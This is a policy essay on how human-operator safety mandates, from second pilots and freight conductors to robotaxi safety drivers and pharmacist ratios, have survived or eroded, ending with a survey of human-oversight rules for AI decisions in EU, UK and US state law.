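Tesla has been slower than Waymo to remove staff from its cars. It told Markey that its Austin service had been "fully autonomous" since June 2025, but employees initially rode along to monitor the cars, and Tesla began offering some rides without them in January 2026. In California, it still used drivers in early 2026 because it had only the first of the state's three permits. A former Tesla manager has since sued the company, alleging that its robotaxi operations in Houston were severely understaffed, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

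The clearest attempt to make the safety driver permanent is in Minneapolis, where Waymo has been testing with people at the wheel. A proposed ordinance would require every robotaxi to have a licensed driver within immediate reach of the controls, paid at least the minimum wage. Council member Robin Wonsley said the ordinance, called "Workers Drive Minneapolis", was about both safety and protecting immigrant workers from automation (Hughes, *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, 2026). Waymo called it a "de facto ban". The council was due to hold a final vote on October 1, and the mayor, who had criticized the ordinance, could veto it, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026).

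The ordinance would protect jobs more reliably than it would prevent crashes. Waymo's cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the Tempe crash showed how badly a bored monitor can perform. A monitor would be more useful when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or drives into a police operation, because the monitor could move the car.

San Diego's council also called for more safeguards in September, after robotaxis impeded first responders (Trevellyan (2026), in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). California's new rules address that problem without requiring a person in the car. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, give responders a way to move a vehicle manually, and order their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of being told.

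## Loosening a mandate without repealing it

The same federal department handles a company's request to run driverless trucks without warning triangles and a railroad's request to send out fewer track inspectors, but the two requests have to meet different legal tests. In each case the rule stays in force for everyone else.

### Six tests compared

The party that wants to depart from a safety rule has to make the case under all six of the following tests. The FAA's procedure for exemptions is in *General Rulemaking Procedures* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. In the U.S. Code, Congress set the test for railroads in *General authority*, for trucks in *Waivers, exemptions, and pilot programs*, and for new vehicles in *General exemptions*. SOLAS, the ship-safety convention, has a rule on "equivalents", which acts.co.za's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* reproduces. The FAA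 also makes equivalent-safety findings when it certifies an aircraft.

| Route | What the applicant must show | Baseline | Time limit | Public notice | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA exemption | A public benefit, and either no harm to safety or safety at least equal to the rule's | The rule | Set case by case | Published summary, usually with 20 days for comment | FAA |
| FAA equivalent-safety finding | Other features make up for the requirement the design doesn't meet | The unmet requirement | None while the design's certificate lasts | No comment period | FAA |
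| Railroad waiver | It is in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety" | Not defined | None in the statute, but a review after six years | Published application and time for comment | FRA |
| Truck exemption | It would probably be at least as safe | The same operation without the exemption | Five years, renewable | Published application and time for comment | FMCSA, which must revoke it if safety falls |
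| Vehicle exemption on overall safety | The vehicle is at least as safe overall | Vehicles without an exemption | Two years, renewable | Published application and time for comment | The statute lists no grounds |
| SOLAS equivalent | The substitute is "at least as effective" | The equipment or provision that SOLAS requires | None | None, but the flag state reports to IMO | The flag state |

The ship test leaves the most to the regulator's judgment. A flag state can satisfy itself "by trial thereof or otherwise", so it doesn't have to run a trial. If it runs one, it must send the results to IMO, which circulates them to other governments. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) describes the new code for autonomous ships as supplementary to SOLAS, so an autonomous ship that lacks something SOLAS requires would presumably still need its flag state to accept a substitute.

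The vehicle statute explicitly allows exemptions because of cost. A manufacturer that makes no more than 10,000 vehicles a year can get an exemption of up to three years if compliance would cause "substantial economic hardship". The manufacturer must have tried in good faith to comply, and the exemption must be consistent with the public interest and the purposes of the law, but the manufacturer doesn't have to prove that its vehicles are as safe as compliant ones. Congress limited the possible harm from exemptions on other grounds by capping sales at 2,500 exempt vehicles a year.

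Opponents have more rights under some of these procedures than others. Anyone can ask FRA to reconsider its decision to grant or refuse a waiver, according to the eCFR's *Waivers*. The FAA's exemption procedure provides for reconsideration only of denied petitions. The FAA may also skip public comment for good cause, and one factor it considers is whether it has granted identical exemptions before, so the public may not get to comment on later exemptions that repeat an earlier one.

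In *Unrules* (2021), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese, Gabriel Scheffler and Daniel Walters argue that American agencies follow fewer procedures and face less court review when they lift obligations than when they impose them. The railroad and truck statutes are partial exceptions, since both require notice, comment and published decisions.

### Track inspectors and the choice of baseline

Federal rules require railroads to have people inspect busy track twice a week. BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, also uses equipment that automatically measures the track's shape. In January 2021, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) granted BNSF a waiver to have people inspect some routes less often if it used this equipment. BNSF asked to extend the waiver to more routes, but FRA refused, partly because the railroad had not shown that doing so "would improve railroad safety".

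In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ordered FRA to expand the waiver. Smith (2024) wrote for the court in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* that FRA had applied the wrong test, because a waiver must be consistent with safety but doesn't have to improve it.

The result also depends on what regulators compare the waiver with. Compared with human inspections alone, it adds a machine and may well make the track safer. But BNSF could use the machine without permission, so the court and FRA agreed that the right comparison was with a railroad that used the machine and kept all its human inspections. Compared with that, the waiver only takes inspections away. Cassity (2025), writing for a rail union with jobs at stake, correctly used the same comparison to argue against a later waiver, and said that the waiver's real purpose was to cut staff.

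In October 2024, *Federal Railroad Administration's Procedures for Waivers and Safety-Related Proceedings* (FRA, 2024) proposed to define "consistent with railroad safety" as at least as safe as operating without the waiver. A railroad that wanted fewer human inspections would have had to show that its technology made up for the loss. FRA (2024) withdrew the proposal at the end of December, citing limited resources, which left the phrase undefined.

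A year later, FRA (2025) offered all railroads a five-year waiver that cuts human inspections from twice a week to once a week. The railroads' trade association had asked for twice a month. A railroad using the waiver must measure its track by machine at least monthly. If it finds more than two defects per 100 miles, it must return to the full number of human inspections the following week. FRA will publish monthly results and can pause a railroad's waiver over safety concerns even if it has met every condition.

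These safeguards are much stronger than those most of the mandates in earlier sections had when regulators loosened them. But the automatic trigger counts only defects in the track's geometry, such as rails that are too far apart. In 2023, FRA pointed out that the machines can't directly detect poor drainage, failing crossties, or defects in switches and joint bars. If these problems get worse because inspectors come half as often, they won't set off the trigger. The monthly reports might even show fewer of them, because inspectors would be looking less often.

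Earlier tests had not settled how many human inspections a railroad needs. Several participating railroads never reduced their inspections below the legal minimum. FRA now says data from a railroad that doesn't cut inspections can't show that cutting them is safe.

### What a record without accidents can prove

Suppose a new arrangement completes N operations without an accident. If the true accident rate is p per operation, the chance of this is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e⁻ᵖᴺ. That chance falls to 5% when pN is about 3. The 95% upper limit on the accident rate is therefore about 3/N, a result known as the "rule of three". The rule assumes the operations are independent and equally risky.

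To show that the accident rate is below one in 10 million flights, a company needs about 30 million flights without an accident. If each of the 6,949 aircraft in the US commercial fleet makes four flights a day, the whole fleet would take about three years to fly that many. An airline with 100 aircraft would take about 205 years. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 47 million flights.

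Proving that a new arrangement is as safe as an old one is even harder. If both have a true rate of one accident per 10 million operations, the new one has only a 5% chance of completing 30 million without an accident. More data wouldn't help, because a company can pass this test reliably only if its arrangement is safer than the old one. Even if a regulator allowed a margin, a company would need about 100 million operations for an 80% chance of showing that it had not doubled the accident rate, and this assumes no uncertainty about the old rate.

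Suppose an airline's old crews had one accident in every 10 million flights, and the airline then makes one million flights with smaller crews. Even if the smaller crews have no accidents, the airline can rule out only rates above three per million, which is 30 times the old rate. If the law makes the airline prove from its accident record that smaller crews are as safe, it will fail even if they are twice as safe.

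If opponents have to prove that the smaller crew is more dangerous, they will almost certainly lose instead. One accident in a million flights would not be enough, since a crew as safe as the old one would have at least one about 10% of the time. The opponents would need at least two, and the chance of that is less than 2% even if the smaller crew had doubled the risk.

The burden of proof can therefore determine the outcome before anyone collects data. It helped keep the second pilot in the cockpit and loosen Medicare's supervision rule. Agencies can't always wait for better evidence. For example, FMCSA has 180 days to decide on a truck exemption, and FRA has nine months to decide on a waiver.

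The same problem makes it hard to revoke an exemption. FMCSA must immediately revoke one that "has resulted in a lower level of safety", but a small fleet could operate for years before its record showed even a large increase in rare crashes. The truck statute also allows pilot programs, which must have enough participants for statistically valid findings and can last no more than three years. Perhaps no realistic program could meet both conditions for rare accidents.

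More frequent harms are easier to measure. If 2,500 exempt cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 125 million miles. They would have about 26 serious-injury crashes at the human rate Waymo uses for its cities, enough to reveal a large difference, but only one or two deaths at the national rate. Regulators can also count warning signs, as FRA does with track defects, provided they count the problems the person used to catch.

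### How temporary relief becomes permanent

FRA can waive a rule in an emergency without prior notice, but only for 60 days. It can renew the waiver only after public notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Many emergency measures from 2020 lasted much longer, including state orders allowing notaries to work by video. By the time such a measure expires, people have bought equipment for the new practice and come to depend on it, so restoring the old rule takes that practice away from them.

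Ordinary waivers can last for decades. The Long Island Rail Road, a New York commuter railroad, still inspects its track less often than the standard rule requires, under a waiver from the 1970s that has no expiry date. Similar waivers for two other commuter railroads expired in 2022. Both railroads had asked for renewals, but FRA had not decided either request by December 2025.

Congress can also make an exemption permanent before the exemption has much of a track record. In December 2015, according to the U.S. Code, it made permanent three exemptions from truck drivers' working-hours rules, covering livestock, commercial beehives and perishable construction products. FMCSA had published all three that same year.

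The railroad statute has a more careful procedure. Once a waiver has been in effect for six years, FRA has a year to review whether it should become a general rule. The agency must consider the safety record under the waiver and whether other railroads would probably match it. The second question matters because railroads that apply for waivers may be better run or better equipped than the rest.

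In July 2025, FRA proposed turning a group of long-standing waivers into rules, and AASHTO Journal's *FRA Finalizes Collection of Deregulatory Actions* reports that the agency has since done so. Some of the proposals were minor, such as one on marking requirements for old freight cars used by tourist and historic railroads.

*In Defense of Big Waiver* (2013), by the legal scholars David Barron and Todd Rakoff, defends broad waiver powers as a way to update laws that Congress is too divided to amend. Their argument is strongest when waivers expire and companies have to report what happened, as FRA's new inspection waiver requires. Regulators can also end old waivers. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Prior waivers* set an expiry date of June 8, 2017, five years after the rule took effect, for older locomotive waivers that had none.

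### When the effect changes and the text doesn't

The political scientist Jacob Hacker, in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), uses the term "drift" for how a policy's effects can change with circumstances while its text stays the same. For instance, a minimum wage that legislators never raise buys less every year as prices rise. People who benefit from drift only have to stop others from updating the law, rather than win a vote to repeal it.

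Supervision ratios can drift too. In the earlier pharmacy example, a pharmacist with three technicians had 60 seconds for each prescription. If new equipment doubled the technicians' output, the pharmacist would have only 30 seconds, although the legal limit would still be three technicians. Ratio creep has the same effect but is easier to see, because someone has to change the limit.

Drift can also make a mandate stricter. Once some trucks no longer needed drivers, the warning-triangle rule became an obstacle to running them, and people who wanted to keep drivers benefited from leaving it unchanged.

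Other quiet changes come from small decisions. When a legislature defines a video call as "presence", it changes the effect of every statute that uses the word, including some its members may not have considered. States opted out of Medicare's supervision rule one at a time until more than half had done so, and no federal official ever had to show that ending supervision in most of the country was safe.

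### How to recognise nominal supervision

A role can change a great deal and still protect people. Four measurements help distinguish such a role from one that remains only as a formal requirement.

| Measurement | How to check it | Sign of nominal supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Divide the supervisor's available time by the number of cases, and compare the result with the time a careful check takes | There isn't enough time to examine a case |
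| Information | Compare what the supervisor sees with what someone would need to spot a mistake | The supervisor sees only the conclusion of the worker or machine |
| Power to stop | Find out whether the supervisor can intervene before any harm occurs, without permission or punishment | The review comes too late, or stopping the work puts the supervisor's job at risk |
| Frequency of intervention | Count corrections, and compare them with an independent count of errors | The supervisor corrects few of the errors |

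A serious failure on any one of the first three can be enough. Chart review two weeks after a visit fails on the power to stop, because even a careful doctor is reading too late to intervene in that visit. A notary on video has about as much time as in person and can still refuse to proceed, so video notarization looks like lawful adaptation for routine documents.

The number of interventions does not by itself show how well a supervisor catches errors. Suppose a supervisor approves 10,000 cases and corrects five. If an independent audit shows that 1% of the cases originally contained errors, the supervisor caught at most five of about 100. If the audit finds that only 0.05% did, there were about five errors, and the supervisor may have caught them all. The audit should also count correct decisions that the supervisor changed to wrong ones.

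Where real errors are too rare to measure, an employer or regulator can plant errors, provided someone removes them before they cause harm. Airport security services already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of bags. Testers can plant as many errors as they need, so the sample size required by the rule of three is much less of an obstacle. A supervisor who misses 60 out of 60 planted errors almost certainly catches fewer than 5% of that kind of error.

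Testers should also check whether anything else catches the errors that the supervisor misses. If other equipment or staff catch nearly all of them, ending the role may do the public little harm. If nothing does, people are relying on a check that nobody is making, and giving each supervisor fewer cases may be a better remedy than repeal.

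## What decided which mandates survived

As of late 2026, federal rules still require a second pilot on American airliners and a second crew member on most freight trains. In the other seven cases, the human operator is gone in many places, or the law now requires less.

| Mandate | Justification | Replacement | Who paid | Main defenders | Legal form | Decisive accident | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
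| Flight engineer | Relieve pilots of mechanical work | Automated systems, simpler cockpits | Airlines | Pilots' and engineers' unions | Weight threshold, then a workload standard | 1947 crashes helped create it | Gone from new designs |
| Second pilot | Share the work, take over from a sick colleague | Automation and pilot monitoring, still unproven | Airlines | Pilots' unions | Headcount in operating rules | None | In force |
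| Second freight crew member | Catch errors, help in emergencies | Automatic braking, alerters | Railroads | Rail unions, some states | Contracts and state laws, then a federal headcount rule | Lac-Mégantic | In force, with exceptions |
| Train guards and metro drivers | Doors, driving, evacuation | Cameras, platform doors, automatic trains | Train operators | Rail unions | Mostly contracts and safety approvals | None | Kept on some lines, gone from others |
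| Ship radio officer | Hear and send distress calls | Automated radio and satellite alerts | Shipowners | Radio officers' union | Treaty and statute | Titanic | Gone |
| Notary in the room | Confirm identity and consent | Video, identity checks, recordings | Signers | Some notaries | State statutes | None | Notary remains, but 47 states allow video |
| Pharmacist's close supervision | Catch wrong drugs and doses | Technicians, barcodes, cameras | Pharmacies | Some pharmacists, a health union | State ratio limits | None | Pharmacist remains, but 26 states have no ratio limit |
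| Doctor supervising nurses | Handle difficult cases, answer for care | Nurses working independently | Nurses and hospitals | Doctors' associations | State laws, Medicare condition | None | Dropped in about half the states |
| Safety driver | Correct the automation | Better automation, remote staff | Vehicle developers | Teamsters, some city politicians | State permits | None with a lasting effect | Not required once a company qualifies |

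### Testing the explanations

The readiness of a replacement explains more of the cases in the table than any other factor. Flight engineers and radio officers were dropped after machines had taken over most of their work, while no machine can yet do everything a second pilot does. Waymo's cars lost their safety drivers before most self-driving trucks did because the cars were ready sooner. Physician supervision fits this pattern only if a trained nurse counts as the replacement, since no new machine was involved. Metros fit less well because London has kept drivers on trains that largely drive themselves, although its tunnels were never ready for trains without staff.

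This explanation is circular if a technology counts as ready whenever a regulator accepted it. A fairer test is whether the technology had already worked somewhere. Two-pilot jets had been in airline service for about 15 years when the 1981 task force endorsed the DC-9-80. The automated distress system had no such record when IMO's members adopted it in 1988, but ships still lost their radio officers.

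Large savings explain why firms fight mandates, but they are a poor guide to which mandates survive. The requirement for a second pilot has survived even though that pilot is the most expensive person in the table. Most notaries charge only a few dollars, yet the requirement to meet one in person has nearly disappeared. The outcome also depends on how much a firm must spend to get the savings, as the cost of rebuilding the London Underground for driverless trains showed.

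Organized workers have mostly won delays or money rather than permanent protection. The mandates for a second pilot, a freight conductor and a New York subway conductor have survived with strong unions behind them, but the pilots' union was just as strong when it lost the third cockpit seat in 1981. Radio officers, railroad firemen and brakemen also lost, as did doctors in about half the states, even though doctors have one of the best-funded lobbies in the country. Notaries have no comparable organization, yet the law still requires them.

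A union is better able to protect a mandate when politicians need its members' votes. In June 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had 57 deregulatory efforts under way, and its acting head said it had to remove ten rules for every new one, according to Progressive Railroading's *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says* (2025). The largest railroads also asked the administration to repeal the two-person crew rule (FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*), but the administration defended it in court. In May 2026 President Trump backed the Railway Safety Act, a bill that would require two-person crews by law. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) linked his support to Republicans' efforts to win union votes in the midterm elections.

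Public fear of flying probably helps keep the second pilot in the cockpit. *Plane Crashes and Public Policy* (Cobb and Primo, 2003) cites a poll from the days after TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, in which 83% of regular fliers wanted more spending on airline safety even if tickets cost more. The poll measured concern about flying in general, and no similar polls cover all nine cases. Fear does not explain why freight trains kept their conductors, since few people ever see one, or why passengers in Paris accepted driverless trains.

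Written public support is no better at predicting whether a mandate survives. The FRA's 2016 proposal for two-person crews drew 1,545 comments in favour and 39 against, according to *Missouri Congressman again seeks to overturn two-person crew rule*. The agency withdrew that proposal but adopted its 2022 one, which drew about as lopsided a response.

Headcount rules have a mixed record. The best evidence that they help comes from the cockpit, where two kinds of rule apply to the same aircraft. The workload standard let manufacturers design out the flight engineer, but a separate rule setting a minimum number of pilots now prevents airlines from removing another person. However, Congress repealed the headcount requirement for radio officers, and legislators have kept raising pharmacy ratios, which are also fixed numbers.

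Exceptions can make a headcount rule easier to defend, but they can also give its opponents an argument for repeal. The FRA's 2022 proposal would have banned one-person crews on trains carrying hazardous materials. The final rule let existing one-person operations continue and let railroads apply to start new ones, and the Eleventh Circuit cited this flexibility as a reason the rule was sensible. The railroads point to one-person trains on hundreds of smaller lines as evidence that the rule is unnecessary.

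The requirement to show equal safety fits the outcomes in the table nearly as well as technology does. Manufacturers have to show it before airlines can drop the second pilot, and large railroads have to show it before dropping the conductor. Governors could drop Medicare's supervision rule by sending a letter, and California's test for driverless cars is "unreasonable risk", which doesn't require them to be as safe as a car with a safety driver. The radio officer is the exception, because the Federal Communications Commission found the alternatives for repairs at sea as effective, and the officer still lost the job.

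However, political support may explain both why a mandate has a strict test and why it survives. The FRA wrote its test into the same rule that required the conductor, after a change of administration and with little new evidence. The European test for single-pilot flying is stronger evidence that the burden of proof matters, because regulators there have been willing to study smaller crews and still can't approve them.

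When a mandate can end seems to depend on when a replacement becomes available. How many years it lasts after that depends on the burden of proof and the politics.

### Accidents that changed a mandate and accidents that didn't

Scholars often say that regulation follows tragedy. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007), a study of the American drug law of 1938, presents this as an alternative to capture theory, which holds that regulation serves the industry it covers. The accidents in the nine cases had very different effects.

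| Accident | Deaths | Was the relevant person missing? | Effect on the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, 1912 | More than 1,500 | Yes, a nearby ship's radio operator had gone off duty | Created a continuous radio watch |
| Airline crashes, 1947 | Dozens | No flight engineer, but this caused none of them | Helped create the flight engineer rule |
| Chemotherapy error in Ohio, 2006 | 1 | No, a pharmacist approved the mixture | Did not stop states from abolishing ratios |
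| Lac-Mégantic, 2013 | 47 | Yes, the engineer worked alone | Restored two-person crews on Canadian oil trains and slowed the move to one-person crews in the US |
| Germanwings, 2015 | 150 | Yes, the captain was locked out | Created a two-person cockpit recommendation, relaxed after 16 months |
| Hayes & Harlington, 2015 | 0 | Yes, the train had no guard | None |
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | 1 | No, a safety driver sat at the wheel | None in California, which soon opened driverless permits |
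| Cruise in San Francisco, 2023 | 0 | Yes, the car was empty | Restored safety drivers for one company |
| East Palestine, 2023 | 0 | No, the train had three people aboard | No law yet |

The absence of an operator seems to matter more to a mandate's survival than the number of deaths. When someone was absent, the public could easily imagine that person preventing the accident, and officials could respond by requiring one. Nobody had to prove that the person would have prevented it. After Lac-Mégantic, for example, investigators did not list the one-person crew as a cause. When the operator was present and failed, as in Tempe, the accident was used to argue for better machines or better supervision of the person monitoring them.

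Many deaths in a single accident still help a mandate survive, because they bring attention. In the week TWA Flight 800 killed 230 people, 842 died on American roads. Cobb and Primo note that the crash became the year's top news story, while the national media covered none of the road accidents. They warn that the remedies proposed after disasters are often cosmetic. The recommendation after the Germanwings crash to keep two people in the cockpit may be an example, since the second person could be a flight attendant.

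A ready proposal makes a quick response possible. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), John Kingdon argued that an idea reaches the agenda when a recognized problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together during a brief "policy window". Canada could act within 17 days of Lac-Mégantic because two-person crews were already familiar. The American agency took almost 11 years because it had to build a case for its rule and was set back by a change of administration.

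An organized sponsor can keep a proposal alive long after the political opportunity for it should have passed. Investigators blamed the East Palestine derailment on an overheated wheel bearing, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*. A two-person crew requirement would not have fixed that, but supporters put one in the bill that followed. It failed in that Congress, but a House committee added it to a larger transport bill in May 2026 by 54 votes to 11. After Democrats won the midterms, the senator preparing to lead the Commerce Committee called it "absolutely" a priority (Datoc and Sivak, 2026, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*).

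Accidents can also speed up the replacement of human operators. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists nineteenth-century railroad accidents as a trigger for laws requiring safety equipment. Equipment such as the air brake later left brakemen with much less to do.

Disaster research only partly supports applying any of this to operator mandates. Birkland's *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, not train crews or hospitals. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* compared countries and found no link between experiencing floods, storms or similar events and adopting policies to reduce their harm. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, a study of Swiss floods, points out that the same event can produce very different reactions, so the event's own features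 can't fully explain them.

Kingdon interviewed people in Washington about transport and health policy, and found that crises moved transport policy more, partly because harm in transport is more visible and concentrated. The nine cases fit that finding. A plane crash kills many people in one place, while a rushed pharmacist harms one patient at a time, often without anyone else learning of it.

### Who had enough at stake to organize

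The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot to lose organize more easily than large groups whose members each lose a little. Each American railroad conductor or yardmaster, for example, stands to lose a whole income, while their combined pay comes to only about $11 a year per American.

But railroads, airlines and hospital companies have concentrated interests too. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called disputes of this kind "interest-group politics", in which two organized sides fight and the public mostly watches. The theory therefore predicts who will take part better than who will win. It works best for the notary rules, where lenders, title insurers and software companies wanted to allow video and no equally strong group wanted to keep requiring people to meet in person.

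Researchers have tested these ideas on some of the relevant industries. Wilson's 1980 collection, *The Politics of Regulation*, included studies of the American regulators of airlines, shipping and drugs. In *The Demand for Healthcare Regulation* (2017), Benjamin McMichael found that states were more likely to restrict nurse practitioners when doctors' groups spent more on politics, and less likely when hospitals did. This comes closer to a real test than the nine cases can, although groups may spend more where they already expect to win.

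### Paying workers to accept the change

Employers have three main ways to win workers' acceptance: wait for people to retire, move them to other work, or share the savings. Waiting is slow. If 5% of workers leave each year and nobody replaces them, 60% of the posts remain after ten years. Sharing the savings through a buyout can be much faster. Two years' pay for an average conductor is $158,200, which a railroad would recover in about two years if it could legally run the train without a conductor.

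| Case | What workers got | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Railroad firemen | Protection for long-serving workers | Nine years from the arbitration award to a lasting settlement |
| Freight brakemen | A share of the savings for those who stayed | Crews shrank through many separate contracts |
| Paris Line 1 | A promise that no driver would lose a job | Conversion finished with little conflict |
| Southern | A 28.5% rise over five years for drivers, and supervisor jobs for guards | Drivers settled, guards' union kept fighting |

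These deals suggest that redeployment works best when the employer has other jobs for people and promises those jobs before the change begins, as in Paris. Pilots working as flight engineers could also move to another cockpit seat because they were already qualified for it, whereas a mechanic in the same job would have had to leave the cockpit. That may help explain why the pilots' resistance ended so quickly in 1981.

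The money in these deals often goes to the workers who can still stop the service, who at Southern were the drivers rather than the guards. Such a deal makes a role easier to remove, partly because it gives the two groups different interests.

Professions have accepted concessions other than money. Wisconsin's medical society, for example, stopped opposing a bill to let nurses practice independently once legislators had added limits to it. Radio officers had more than ten years' notice, but there is little sign that they got a comparable bargain. No case shows what would have happened without a deal, so it is hard to say how many years of delay compensation avoided.

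### What nine cases can't settle

Nine cases are too few to test seven explanations. If each explanation predicted whether a mandate survived by tossing a coin for each case, there would be a 48% chance that at least one explanation matched seven or more of the nine outcomes. The explanations also overlap, since unions tend to be strong in industries where accidents are visible and regulators demand proof.

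The cases come mostly from the United States and Britain, where separate states, companies and courts give opponents many chances to reopen a dispute. Several outcomes could still change. Congress could make the freight rule permanent, and one successful demonstration of a cockpit that detects a sick pilot could weaken the strongest argument for keeping a second pilot.

Contested mandates are also the best documented, so they dominate the table. Less contested ones may fare differently. While the FRA was defending the crew rule, members of Congress were asking it not to rescind certification requirements for dispatchers and signal workers (Progressive Railroading's *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements*). These workers affect safety too, but the public seldom hears about them, and a regulator looking for ten rules to remove may find their certification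 requirements easier to cut.

Other mandates that caused little dispute have lasted. For decades, American airlines have had to carry about one flight attendant for every 50 seats, a rule that has been argued over much less than cockpit staffing. That fits the technology explanation, because no machine can evacuate a cabin. The 1983 staffing numbers for nuclear control rooms have also lasted, though they were rarely tested because few new reactors were built.

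New Jersey's ban on self-service gasoline is harder to explain. The state has required attendants to pump gasoline since 1949, officially for safety. Self-service pumps work almost everywhere else, the attendants have no powerful union, and no famous fire explains why the rule has lasted. Oregon, which had a similar rule, allowed self-service across the state in 2023. New Jersey's ban has probably survived because many drivers like having someone else fill the tank, which none of the seven explanations covers.

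## Human oversight requirements for AI and whether they will erode

Most laws that require people to oversee AI are new, and legislators have already postponed or narrowed several of them. The laws also differ in how much human involvement they require. Some require a person to make the decision, some let a machine decide but give the affected person a right to human review, and some require only that someone be able to step in.

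### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit checks and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. Nobody has to approve each decision, so Article 14 alone would let an employer's software reject 1,000 applicants overnight as long as an overseer was able to stop it.

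The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This headcount rule already has a large exception, because EU or national lawmakers can drop the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

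European data protection law goes further for individual decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A company can still automate such a decision if a law allows it, a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents. In the last two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. That makes it harder to avoid the restriction by having a bank employee approve decisions that simply follow the score.

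American states have written narrower rules for particular fields. Under a 2024 California law, only a doctor or another qualified health professional can deny care as medically unnecessary, though a health plan's software can approve it. A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy, and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts.

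| Law | Decisions covered | What a person must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Those involving high-risk systems | Be able to intervene | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Those with serious effects on a person | Decide, or usually review on request if an exception applies | In force since 2018 |
| UK data law, Articles 22A–22D | Those with serious effects on a person | Review on request, or decide if sensitive data is involved, with exceptions | In force since February 2026 |
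| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Jobs, loans, housing, insurance and others | Review on request, if commercially reasonable | Starts January 2027 |
| California privacy rules | Jobs, loans, housing, health care and education | Decide for people who opt out, or hear appeals, with exceptions | Start January 2027 |
| California health insurance law | Denials of care on medical grounds | Decide | In force since January 2025 |
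| Illinois therapy law | Therapy | Decide | In force since August 2025 |

California's privacy rules apply only if software replaces human decision-making. A company avoids them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer can therefore either tell applicants about the software and let them opt out or appeal, or pay someone to review its recommendations. If the reviewer is cheaper, the rules will create many reviewing jobs, and regulators will have to find out which are nominal.

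### What lawmakers have loosened so far

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a week before the deadline postponed them. According to National Law Review, systems used in fields such as employment, education and credit now have until December 2, 2027. Those built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, so it delayed the human oversight mandate without weakening it. But no company has yet had to comply, and companies can ask for another delay before anyone has come to rely on the rule.

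The Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that the change was missing from a draft compromise among member states. The member states agreed a position on the wider package in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

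Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with rules that took full effect on February 5, 2026. A company can now automate most serious decisions if it informs people, lets them contest the result and provides human intervention on request. The old restriction still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Erskine-Fox describes this change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

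The British law could prevent nominal supervision because it treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful" human involvement. A clerk who approves everything shouldn't satisfy that test. However, ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful. The same section sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions don't count as solely automated if a person had an opportunity to influence them.

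Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the change partly to industry pressure and a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects it to a wider fear of overregulation, citing the EU's delay and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws as other signs of that fear.

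Colorado's old law would have required human review of an appeal if it was "technically feasible", except when an appeal would harm the person. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a company to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so the company can cite the cost of review as a reason not to provide it. But the new law defines review much better. The reviewer must be trained, consider the primary evidence, have authority to override the decision, and not default to the system's output.

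In August, the state's attorney general published draft rules that would have strengthened this definition. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, the rules called for a reviewer who was protected from pressure by managers, barred from using automated decision tools in the review and, where feasible, independent of the original decision-maker. They also created a presumption that review was commercially reasonable if someone faced a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need such as housing.

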